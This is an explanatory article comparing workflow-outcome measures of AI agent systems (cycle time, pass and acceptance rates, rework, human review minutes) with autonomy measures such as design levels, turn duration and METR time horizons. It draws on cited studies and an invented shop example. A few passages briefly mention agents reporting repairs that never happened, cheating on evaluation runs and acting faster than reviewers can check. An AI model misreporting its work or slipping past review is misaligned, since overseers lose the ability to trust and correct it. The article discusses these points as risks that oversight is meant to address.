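# Judging AI agent systems by workflow outcomes instead of autonomy

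## What does it mean to judge an agent system by its workflow?

An AI agent is a computer system that works through a task in steps. An AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending a message. Software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. This repeats until the task is complete or something stops it. Companies use agents to answer customers, search documents, and write and fix software.

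A *workflow* is the whole path that work takes from the request to an accepted result, including the waiting, the checking and the repairs. Judging an agent system by its workflow means measuring what happens to the work along that path, such as how long it takes, how often it passes its checks, and how well the process holds up when conditions change. People can also describe an agent by its independence, such as how many hours it runs without help or which decisions it may take alone.

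### What belongs to an agent system

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that computer scientists have used it in disparate ways since the 1970s and that leading companies still stress different things. OpenAI's definition emphasizes doing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes a model directing its own process and tool use. *Agentic AI* (2026), an article by the French data protection authority CNIL, reports that the OECD found around ten proposed definitions. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a recap of a Brookings Institution workshop, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) suggest treating agency as a matter of degree and asking instead what a system can do, what its deployment makes possible and how it fails. For joint tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners abroad described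 LLM agents as systems that use a base model to reason through problems, plan, use tools and carry out tasks.

A model alone cannot open a file or run a test. It takes in text or images and returns text, so other software has to carry out these actions. That software, called the *harness* or sometimes the scaffold, gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs its loop of actions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, uses the formula Agent = Model + Harness, which Trivedy's articles for the software company LangChain made popular in early 2026.

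In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) names four things a harness must have and describes what is left when one is missing. Without a loop, the model answers once and stops. Without tools, it can neither read nor change the code that needs fixing. Without a way to decide what enters and leaves the context window, which holds the limited text the model can take in at a time, old test logs and file listings crowd out what matters. The fourth is control, meaning at least one limit, check or fixed action that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Without it, an agent may report a repair that never happened, and nothing would catch the error.

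The word "harness" also has an older use in testing, which is easy to confuse with an agent's harness. An *evaluation harness* is the software that sets tasks for an agent, records its steps and grades the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the two and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating its harness and model working together.

What to count as part of an agent is a matter of choice. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent as the model and the harness. It separates the agent from the task (which includes permissions), the workspace (the files, applications and records on which the agent acts), the outcome and its verification. The term *agent system* is broader and includes one or more models, their harness, tools and permissions, and the people who direct or check them.

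GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which takes on a programming task and prepares a change to the code, shows why permissions and people matter. Only people with write access to a project can set the agent to work. The agent can push its changes to a single branch, a line of changes separate from the main code, but it cannot approve or merge them. A person has to do that, and the user who asked for the change is not allowed to approve it. By default, automated jobs such as test runs do not start until someone with write access has reviewed the agent's code and approved the run. If only these rules or the reviewer changed, the same model in the same harness might deliver at a quite different speed.

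### One defect, from report to rollback

In an invented example of a workflow, an online shop's checkout charges postage twice when a customer pays with a gift card. The shop's repair agent submits each fix as a *pull request*, a proposed change to a software project that goes through checks and review before anyone merges it into the main version of the code.

| Time | Event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
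| Monday 09:00 | A support worker reports the defect | Cycle time starts |
| Monday 09:20 | A developer assigns the report to the agent | The agent's work begins |
| Monday 10:00 | The agent submits a pull request | A change exists, unchecked |
| Monday 10:10 | The automated tests fail: the change breaks a discount | Validation gate (tests); rework goes back to the agent |
| Monday 10:30 | The agent submits a repair, and the tests pass at 10:40 | Same gate, passed |
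| Monday 15:00 | A reviewer asks for a new test that reproduces the defect | Validation gate (human review); rework goes back to the agent |
| Monday 15:20 | The agent adds the test, and all tests pass at 15:30 | Test gate, passed again |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The reviewer approves the fix and merges it | Acceptance; cycle time stops at 24 hours |
| Tuesday 14:00 | The team deploys the new version | Customers get the fix |
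| Friday | Foreign orders turn out to carry no postage at all, and the team rolls the change back | Rework after acceptance |

*Cycle time* is the elapsed time from the start of a piece of work to its accepted completion, so measuring it requires defining both points. In the shop, it runs from the report to the merge. *The Kanban Guide* (2025), a short manual on managing the flow of work, lets each team choose its start and finish points and allows more than one of either. In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, a guide from a long-running research programme on software delivery, Harvey measures from when a change enters the project's version history to when it reaches production. Measured that way from the agent's first version, the postage fix took 28 hours.

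Both conventions count the time work spends waiting. Kanban Guides' *Open Guide to Kanban* (2025), an adaptation of the same manual, counts an item in a queue as work in progress. Of the shop's 24 hours, the agent worked for 80 minutes and the tests ran for 30 minutes. For the remaining 22 hours or so, people were handling the fix or it was waiting for them.

A *validation gate* is a check that work must pass before it moves on, such as a test suite, a simulation or a human review. The shop has two gates, the tests and the review. Many agents also run tests on their own while they are still writing, but these tests are a gate only if a failure holds the work back. In this example, the reviewer both checks the fix and has the authority to accept it.

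*Rework* is work that someone or something has to repeat or repair because it failed a check or caused a fault later. It occurs on Monday morning, on Monday afternoon and again after Friday's rollback. The Monday repairs lengthen the cycle time. Friday's repair comes after the cycle time has ended, so a record that ends at the merge would leave it out. A person may also do the rework instead of the agent. According to GitHub, a reviewer on a Copilot pull request can ask the agent for changes in a comment or push corrections directly.

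*Robustness* is how well performance holds up when wording, tools, data formats or infrastructure change or fail. In the example, this could happen at almost every step. The support worker could describe the same fault in different words, the agent's code search could time out at 09:40, the server that runs the tests could drop its connection, or the shop's address data could arrive in a new format. To test robustness, an evaluator would run the same repair with and without one of these disturbances and compare the final results.

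Google runs a system much like this one, called Passerine. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes how it repairs bugs that people and systems report inside the company. A filter first drops reports that are too vague or need no code change. Passerine then starts several parallel attempts at each remaining bug. In each attempt, the agent has a fixed number of steps in which it can search the code, view and edit files, run particular tests and declare itself finished.

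The resulting patches go through three automatic checks before a person reads them. The first builds the changed code and runs the relevant tests. The second rejects patches with warning signs, such as a failed final test run. In the third, an LLM writes down what a correct fix must do and rejects patches that fall short. Passerine then groups the surviving patches by content and picks one from the largest group, so at most one patch per bug reaches a developer. The bug counts as fixed once the patch passes human review and enters Google's shared codebase. Developers who reviewed these patches told the team that they strongly preferred a fix that comes with a test reproducing the bug, which is what the shop's reviewer asks for on Monday afternoon.

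### Two descriptions of the same system

Two people could give the shop's owner different but accurate descriptions of the agent. One might say that it "runs for hours unattended", and the other that it "delivers an accepted fix in a day, and seven in ten pass review first time".

The claim that an agent "runs for hours unattended" describes its *nominal autonomy*, the independence it has by design or reputation. It concerns the time when the agent acts and no person does. Product descriptions often make this kind of claim. For example, GitHub introduces Copilot cloud agent as "autonomous and asynchronous", although a person must still review and merge what it writes. To check that an agent runs for hours unattended, its owner would need a log of its sessions and a rule for what counts as attending to it.

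The other answer concerns the fixes. "In a day" is a cycle time, which includes the reviewer's lunch and the night between Monday and Tuesday. "Seven in ten" is a *validation pass rate*, the share of attempts that pass a named gate, here human review at the first attempt. The postage fix was one of the three that failed that review. An *acceptance rate*, the share of attempts finally accepted by the person entitled to decide, can be higher. If two of those three fixes pass after rework and the reviewer rejects the third for good, the shop accepts nine fixes in ten. The owner can check these figures from the history of each fix, with times and decisions, without knowing how the agent spent its sessions.

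### Output, outcome and value

The shop's history also shows why a count of fixes is ambiguous. *Output* is what the system produces, in this case the changes it writes. *Outcome* is what happens to those changes, in this case whether they are accepted and still work. *Value* is whether the changes were worth making.

Monday morning's pull request and each of its revisions are output. The merge looks like a good outcome on Tuesday but is a bad one by Friday, so anyone who counts outcomes has to state how many days after acceptance they keep tracking them. Value is separate from both output and outcome. Even a perfect fix would have had little value if the shop sold two gift cards a year and planned to drop them next month.

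Other writers draw these distinctions differently, so their figures need to be read with their definitions in mind. In an essay on measuring the productivity of software developers, Beck and Orosz define an outcome as a change in how customers behave, such as getting stuck less often while signing up. They use "impact" for the revenue, feedback or referrals that come back to the company. Anthropic uses "outcome" for the state of the environment at the end of a test run. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Xu and colleagues count the documents and code that an agent produces as outcomes, much of which others would call output. The Kanban Guides use the label "Value Invalidated" for a finished item that fails to deliver the benefit somebody wanted from it.

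### Where the approach comes from

Much of the vocabulary for judging systems by outcomes comes from operations management, the study of how organisations get work done, though the preference for outcomes has no single founding text. The Kanban Guides trace their method to the Toyota Production System and to the work of Taiichi Ohno and W. Edwards Deming. The version for office work began mostly with a team at Corbis in 2006. Cycle time and *throughput*, the number of work items completed per unit of time, both belong to this tradition.

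Software delivery practice adapted these ideas to code. In *Measure Software Delivery Performance with Four Key Metrics*, Forsgren, Kim and Humble (2021) call for a measure that rewards outcomes, not output, so that nobody gets credit for busywork. They took lead time from lean manufacturing, where it is the time between a customer's request and its fulfillment. Because it is often unclear when to start timing design work, a problem factories rarely have, their measure covers only implementation, testing and delivery.

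According to *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026), the programme's first study in 2014 measured how often teams deploy, how long a change takes to reach production, how long recovery from a failure takes, and what share of changes fail. Its researchers came to see the share of failed changes as a proxy for the rework a team must do. Only in 2024 did they add a direct measure of rework, the share of deployments that are unplanned repairs.

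Agent evaluation is the youngest source. Its tests first covered single answers from a model, then agents that act over many steps. The same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so Anthropic recommends running each task several times. It also describes graders that check the state of files and databases as well as the agent's own account. Xu and colleagues go further, and their unit of analysis is the whole process of completing a piece of digital work, from the request to a result that someone can verify.

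## What do measures of agent autonomy capture?

People who call an agent autonomous may be relying on different kinds of evidence. Some rate the role that a system's design leaves to its user. Others record how long an agent works before it stops or someone intervenes, and others test how difficult a task it can complete without help. A change to the system can affect one of these measures without affecting the others, yet the results often appear side by side as if they measured the same thing.

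### Levels of autonomy by design

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published a ten-level scale of automation in a report on undersea teleoperators (remotely controlled machines). At the lowest level, a person does the whole job, and at the highest, the computer decides and acts by itself. In between, the computer might list options, suggest one, or carry out its suggestion once a person approves. A system's level depends on who decides and who acts, not on how well the job goes.

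Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, take a similar approach. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement, and they name each of five levels after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with a single agent that has the same model, tools, computer and user request at every level. The user asks for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

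| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and proposes code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks for preferences and direction. The user can request changes but cannot take over. |
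| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it needs something, such as a password or a yes to the report's format. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its activity log and switch it off. |

Only the rules of interaction change from row to row, so Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A strong agent that must consult its user before every action can have less autonomy than a weaker one that handles simple, well-defined jobs alone. The researchers do not treat higher levels as better. At level 5, nobody can correct the agent while it works, so small errors can build up over many steps. But they acknowledge that a user who cannot follow very complex material might add errors too.

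Lassiter and Bent define autonomy differently, as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. If a company withdraws an agent's permission to merge code, for example, the agent becomes less autonomous under the definition that Feng and colleagues use, but not under Lassiter and Bent's, because its capacity to operate without guidance hasn't changed.

Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation* to find an agent's level by experiment. The evaluator sets a pass mark and first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it passes, it is at level 5. If not, the evaluator repeats the tasks with a user who grants or refuses approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least user involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level.

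This test does not fit well with the claim that autonomy is a design decision. An agent may fail the unassisted run because its model is too weak, or because its designers made it wait for an approval that never comes. The resulting autonomy level does not distinguish these causes, and a better model could raise it with no change to the design.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, gives each system two ratings. Capability levels, C1 to C5, describe what a system can technically do, from recognising patterns to running an entire operation. Allowed autonomy levels, A1 to A5, describe what the organisation permits, from single tasks started by a person to independent action within set policies. A system's capability limits how much autonomy it can be allowed, and a risk review then determines how far below that limit it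 should stay.

One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and carry out a whole repair, which puts it at C4, but the company runs it at A3, where a person supervises it and approves consequential actions. A bad repair could corrupt downstream data. Another system answers engineers' questions about oil-field equipment. It reaches C3 but may only give advice (A2), partly because engineers cannot undo a wrong choice once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues note that the company could move the data system down to A2 without reassessing its capability. They have not yet studied how these ratings, which are all judgments, vary from one application to another.

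A designed level also doesn't capture how people carry out their role. An agent's level stays the same if its approver clicks "yes" without reading, and Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an open problem. They also point out that agents at neighbouring levels can pose similar risks, such as one that can earn money alone and one that can do so after a single, simple approval. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* puts the amount of work going on at once on a separate axis, which runs from one agent on one task to an orchestrator that works through a backlog, with people stepping in when something fails.

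### Independence in use

Usage records show how much independence people actually give their agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and measured how long each *turn* lasted. A turn starts when Claude Code begins to work and ends when it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Nearly every percentile below the 99th barely changed, so the growth was in a small number of unusually long turns.

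The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. It suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how people supervise. New users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. Experienced users may also attempt harder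 tasks, which would require more human input. Either way, approval data alone would make it look as if these users had stopped supervising.

Claude Code ends many turns itself, most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it. An agent that guessed the user's answer instead of asking would have longer turns and look more autonomous.

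Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy and gives several reasons:

- A faster model finishes the same work sooner. One of the company's own settings makes the same model write 2.5 times as fast.
- Helper agents that work in parallel also shorten turns.
- More ambitious tasks make turns longer.
- The mix of users changes as the product grows.

The company can observe only the combined effect of all this.

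Waiting lengthens turns as well. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines records of Claude Code use at client companies with data from GitHub. The median session lasted one minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. Among the longest runs, one agent had been running for over three hours because it was waiting for automated builds and tests to finish. Another had been checking something every ten minutes without producing any output.

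Jellyfish Research concludes that long-running agents are more productive. The longest turns yielded about 20 times as many commits (saved changes to code) as turns below the 90th percentile, and about 11 times as many merged pull requests. But these figures are per turn, and an agent has far more time to produce a commit in a turn of an hour or more, so they do not show that long runs achieve more per hour.

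One of Anthropic's findings does connect independence with outcomes. Among the company's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic used Claude to sort the sessions by difficulty and to judge which had succeeded. Better models could have produced both trends, so the figures are no evidence that staff would have got better results simply by intervening less.

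Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million individual actions from its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. Claude rated each action's autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders automatically averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. People may let some agents work alone mainly because little can go wrong.

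### Time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of this kind is the *time horizon*, from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so, and the longest take many hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers estimated the times for 21 others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. AI agents then tried every task about eight times, and each run counted as a success or a failure.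 According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation now makes six runs per task and has people check suspicious runs for cheating.

The next step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task, and $t$ is the time the task takes a person. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure sets $h$ and $\beta$ so that the predictions match the agent's successes and failures as closely as possible. With a larger $\beta$, $p$ falls more steeply as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the two logarithms cancel and $p$ is $\sigma(0)$, or 50%, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon.

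Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, the same curve predicts 94% success on tasks that take a person 12 minutes and 20% on tasks that take 25 hours.

METR does not use the agent's running time to calculate a time horizon. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person five hours, whether the agent needs 20 minutes or a whole day. METR says that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but METR does not report exact running times because they vary with the provider and the set-up.

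The misreading is nevertheless common. Jellyfish Research, for example, cites METR's finding that task length doubles every seven months and predicts from it that agents will be able to *run* for up to four hours on a single task by the end of 2026.

Anthropic compared METR's figure of nearly five hours for its model Claude Opus 4.5 with its own 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes. It warned that the two are not directly comparable but still suggested that, together, they show people giving models less latitude than the models can handle. The gap is weak support for that, because METR's figure is based on how long tasks take a person. An agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 42 minutes.

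A two-hour horizon reflects an agent's average success across tasks of about that length, and its chance on any one of them may be far from even. METR gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average is of little use to a company whose work resembles the tasks on which the agent always fails.

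A horizon of several hours also doesn't mean that people can hand all shorter tasks to an agent. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the original paper's main authors points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if an agent needs half as many interventions, its remaining failures will probably be more complex, and each may take a person longer to fix.

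The professionals who set METR's human task times had skills in the field but little or no knowledge of the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups of people on changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. To compare a horizon with a job in a familiar codebase, a developer therefore needs to estimate how long a capable newcomer would take.

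Time horizons depend even more on the field. METR's note reports that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or agents could divide them up. What it means by a long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each step depends on the ones before.

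Estimates of a single model's time horizon are imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend across models is much more reliable than any one model's figure.

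Equal ratios between time horizons may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises roughly linearly elsewhere. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

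METR's original tasks were well specified and had answers that software could score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks, and also much longer ones because the earlier suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A time horizon based on automatically scored tasks does not capture this kind of judgment.

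### Three readings of one repair agent

In the invented case of the shop whose checkout charged postage twice, the repair agent looks fairly independent by design. It writes fixes without consulting anyone, but a person must approve the merge. This is close to level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is an approver, although the reviewer's request for a new test is more like a consultant's contribution. On Zheng and colleagues' permission scale, it is only A3, because a person approves the agent's changes and can reverse them.

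Its usage record has three turns on Monday, of 40, 20 and 20 minutes. The longest is close to the 99.9th percentile of turn length that Anthropic reported for Claude Code, so by this measure the agent looks exceptionally independent.

The agent's time horizon comes from tests run elsewhere, so it does not depend on the shop's rules. Suppose the agent has the five-hour horizon from the earlier example, and a capable newcomer would need an hour for the postage repair. The curve then predicts that the agent will succeed about 80% of the time, if the shop's work resembles the test tasks.

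| Change at the shop | Level by design | Longest turn | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner lets the agent merge its own fixes | Rises | Stays at 40 minutes | Stays the same |
| An equally capable model works twice as fast | Stays the same | Falls to about 20 minutes | Stays the same |
| The agent waits for test results instead of stopping when it submits a fix | Stays the same | Rises to 80 minutes | Stays the same |
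| The shop switches to a model that can do harder tasks | Stays the same | Could move either way | Rises |

When the agent waits for the tests, Monday morning's two turns become one, from 09:20 to 10:40. The agent's longest turn doubles in length, even though the agent writes the same code and the same person approves it. The owner could take all three measurements on Monday, and Friday's rollback would not change them.

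## When do workflow outcomes tell more than autonomy, and when less?

The case for judging agent systems by their outcomes rests on three premises:

1. People who use an agent system want accepted work at a tolerable cost.
2. An organisation can raise an agent's autonomy by changing its permissions, without improving the work.
3. Human effort that an agent removes from one step can return in another, as checking and repair.

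If all three hold, an agent's independence does not by itself show that anyone benefits from it. Autonomy may still coincide with benefit in many cases, and it may matter for other reasons.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise fits most paid work, but people want more from a workflow than accepted results. *The End of Code Review* (2026) lists four purposes of reviewing code: finding defects, enforcing a common style, passing on knowledge, and keeping a team aware of changes to its code. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026), a white paper from a workshop on the future of work, adds learning, career paths and a sense of purpose. Wu, Ziems and colleagues point out in it that the routine tasks easiest to give to an agent are also the ones that teach junior staff to judge work. A company could therefore get cheap accepted fixes for some time while losing the people who can review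 them.

The second premise holds for autonomy by design. For example, if the owner of the invented online shop lets its repair agent merge its own fixes, the agent writes the same code as before, although there may be less waiting for people. The premise does not apply to time horizons, which do not depend on permissions.

Giving an agent more independence can also slow the work down. *The KPIs that actually matter for production AI agents* (Fateh and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that drafts fixes for errors in Google Cloud's documentation. Checking was fast when a technical writer owned the error and the agent assisted, but when the agent owned the error, nobody was sure who should check the fix, and cycle times grew. The team decided to treat the agent as a collaborator.

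For the third premise, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 workers on 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. The workers were 24.3% faster when they used AI for steps within their usual way of working, but 17.7% slower when they handed it whole tasks, largely because they spent time checking and debugging. They chose their own tools and how to use AI, so differences between people or tasks may explain part of the gap.

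Effort can also move from one person to another. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) examined GitHub activity after the launch of Copilot, which then completed code as people typed. Core contributors wrote less code and reviewed more pull requests, across more projects. In a more recent LeadDev survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026). Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

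### Human minutes per accepted result

One figure can capture both the effort an agent saves and the effort it causes. Let $q$ be the minutes that people spend answering the agent's questions in each attempt, $r$ the minutes they spend reviewing it, and $a$ the share of attempts they accept. The human minutes per accepted result are then

$$m = \frac{q + r}{a}$$

Dividing by $a$ accounts for the failed attempts. If every attempt has the same chance $a$ of acceptance, whatever happened before, an accepted result takes an average of $1/a$ attempts, which is 2 when $a$ is 50% and 1.25 when it is 80%.

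In an invented example, a shop compares two repair agents. System A never asks questions, while System B asks about unclear reports before it starts.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per attempt | None | 8 minutes |
| Attempts accepted | 50% | 80% |
| Human minutes per accepted fix, with a 20-minute review | 20/0.5 = 40 | 28/0.8 = 35 |
| Human minutes per accepted fix, with a 5-minute review | 5/0.5 = 10 | 13/0.8 = 16.25 |

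System A is more independent than B, but with a 20-minute review it takes up more human time because half the reviews end in rejection. With a five-minute review, a rejected fix wastes little time, and B's questions take more time than they save. The system that takes up less human time changes at a review time of 13 minutes and 20 seconds. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the same kind of choice mathematically. In that model, a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can also abruptly switch the best choice from doing the work by hand to delegating and checking it, or to delegating without checks.

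B's 30-point lead in acceptance is plausible when requests leave out a lot. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks that agents could normally complete. When five models could question a simulated user on one set of tool-use tasks, they gained 27 to 42 percentage points with two pieces of information missing and 11 to 32 points with one missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates a gain of about 15 points when the goal is unclear. But *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levels off or declines as agents ask more questions, while the burden on the user grows.

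The formula assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. Real failures tend to cluster on particular tasks. METR's GPT-5 agent, for example, failed every run on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. If A can never fix the defects it fails on, each retry only wastes another review.

The shop might therefore allow one attempt and have a developer repair whatever the reviewer rejects. If a repair by hand takes 60 minutes, A takes 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 human minutes per fix and B takes 28 + 0.2 × 60 = 40. With a five-minute review, the figures are 35 and 25. B now takes less human time in both cases, because the shop reviews an agent's work only once per defect with either system. The ranking depends on what the shop does after a failure as well as on how long it spends on review.

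*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, shows how much review and retries can reduce the time a model saves. Experts needed 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its versions about 90 times as fast as the experts, but graders preferred them to the expert's version only 39% of the time. With review and retries included, GPT-5 was 1.39 times as fast. The older GPT-4o was 327 times as fast before review and retries were counted, but took more than twice as long as the expert once they were included.

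Much stronger models have appeared since, but they do not necessarily shorten the review. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that 109 minutes of review would limit GPT-5 to a speedup of 3.6, even if reviewers accepted everything it produced.

*GDPval* also sets a strict standard, since a model's version must beat the expert's to be accepted. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing versions, they called about 29% bad or catastrophic and considered most of the rest usable. These figures imply that a company that accepted everything not bad or catastrophic would accept about 82% of GPT-5's versions and get a speedup of about 2.9 times.

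The same formula gives the average cost per accepted result, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts accepted. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) apply it to the model's fees in *Cost-of-Pass*, again assuming independent attempts. In Fateh and Liu's example, an agent that costs $0.10 per run and fails half the time costs $0.20 per success.

In the shop, people's time costs far more than the model. If developer time costs $1 a minute, model fees are $2 per attempt and each review takes 20 minutes, an accepted fix costs (2 + 20)/0.5 = $44 with A and (2 + 28)/0.8 = $37.50 with B.

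### What a quick review can hide

A five-minute review may be quick because the fixes are easy to check or because the reviewer checks less. Checking less makes the figure look better in two ways, because the review takes less time and a reviewer who overlooks faults accepts more fixes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes shallow review as a rational response when proper checking takes far more effort than clicking "approve" and the consequences of a missed defect seem remote.

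Lijo's remedy is to follow each workflow until someone uses the result, and to count the faults that got through. The time saved per task, divided by the extra faults per task, gives a *break-even defect cost*. If the shorter review saves the shop 30 minutes per accepted fix with A but lets a fault through in five more fixes out of every hundred, the break-even cost is 30/0.05 = 600 minutes. The shorter review is worthwhile only if an average fault takes less than ten hours to fix, and foreign orders without postage could easily take longer.

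Lijo also tested how trust affects checking, using an AI reviewer that compared drafts with company filings. When the reviewer was given an error rate one-tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft than when it was given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none under the true rate. The experiment did not involve human reviewers, who may behave differently.

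By contrast, *The End of Code Review* argues that agents can now serve all four purposes of review at lower cost than people. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations already rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. If agents can replace human reviewers without letting more faults through, $r$ falls towards zero and A's independence becomes a clear advantage. An organisation could test this by comparing the faults that surface after acceptance with and without human review.

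### Errors that nobody can catch in time

Autonomy matters for risk even when outcomes look good, because it affects whether anyone can catch an error before it takes effect. Suppose the shop lets A deploy its own fixes, and one fix in 2,000 deletes customers' orders. There is a 95% chance that the first 100 fixes include no such failure. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 2,000, the shop would need about 6,000 fixes without one. Few organisations could wait that long, so an agent's outcome record is not enough to decide what it may safely do alone.

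Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, argue that an agent's reach should narrow as its independence grows, because people have fewer chances to correct it. In their example, an agent that scans new laws and posts summaries on an internal dashboard can run almost unsupervised because it cannot alter any official record. They see much higher barriers for an agent that files contracts. They add that organisations often keep autonomy low so that an accountable person makes the decision, and that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk applications.

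In *From Assistance to Agency*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) distinguish an agent's authority to repair code from authority to change the rules for approving and releasing it. None of the publicly documented systems they examined let an agent change those rules without human approval. They note that common software delivery measures, such as build time and failure rate, do not show whether an agent stays within its limits.

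This objection is right, but it supports only some measures of autonomy. The changes an agent may make without approval directly affect risk, while the length of its longest run is weak evidence of risk. Requiring approval also doesn't guarantee oversight. Wu and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs the competence, time, information and authority to challenge the result. Tabassi and colleagues warn that agents may act faster than people can review their actions.

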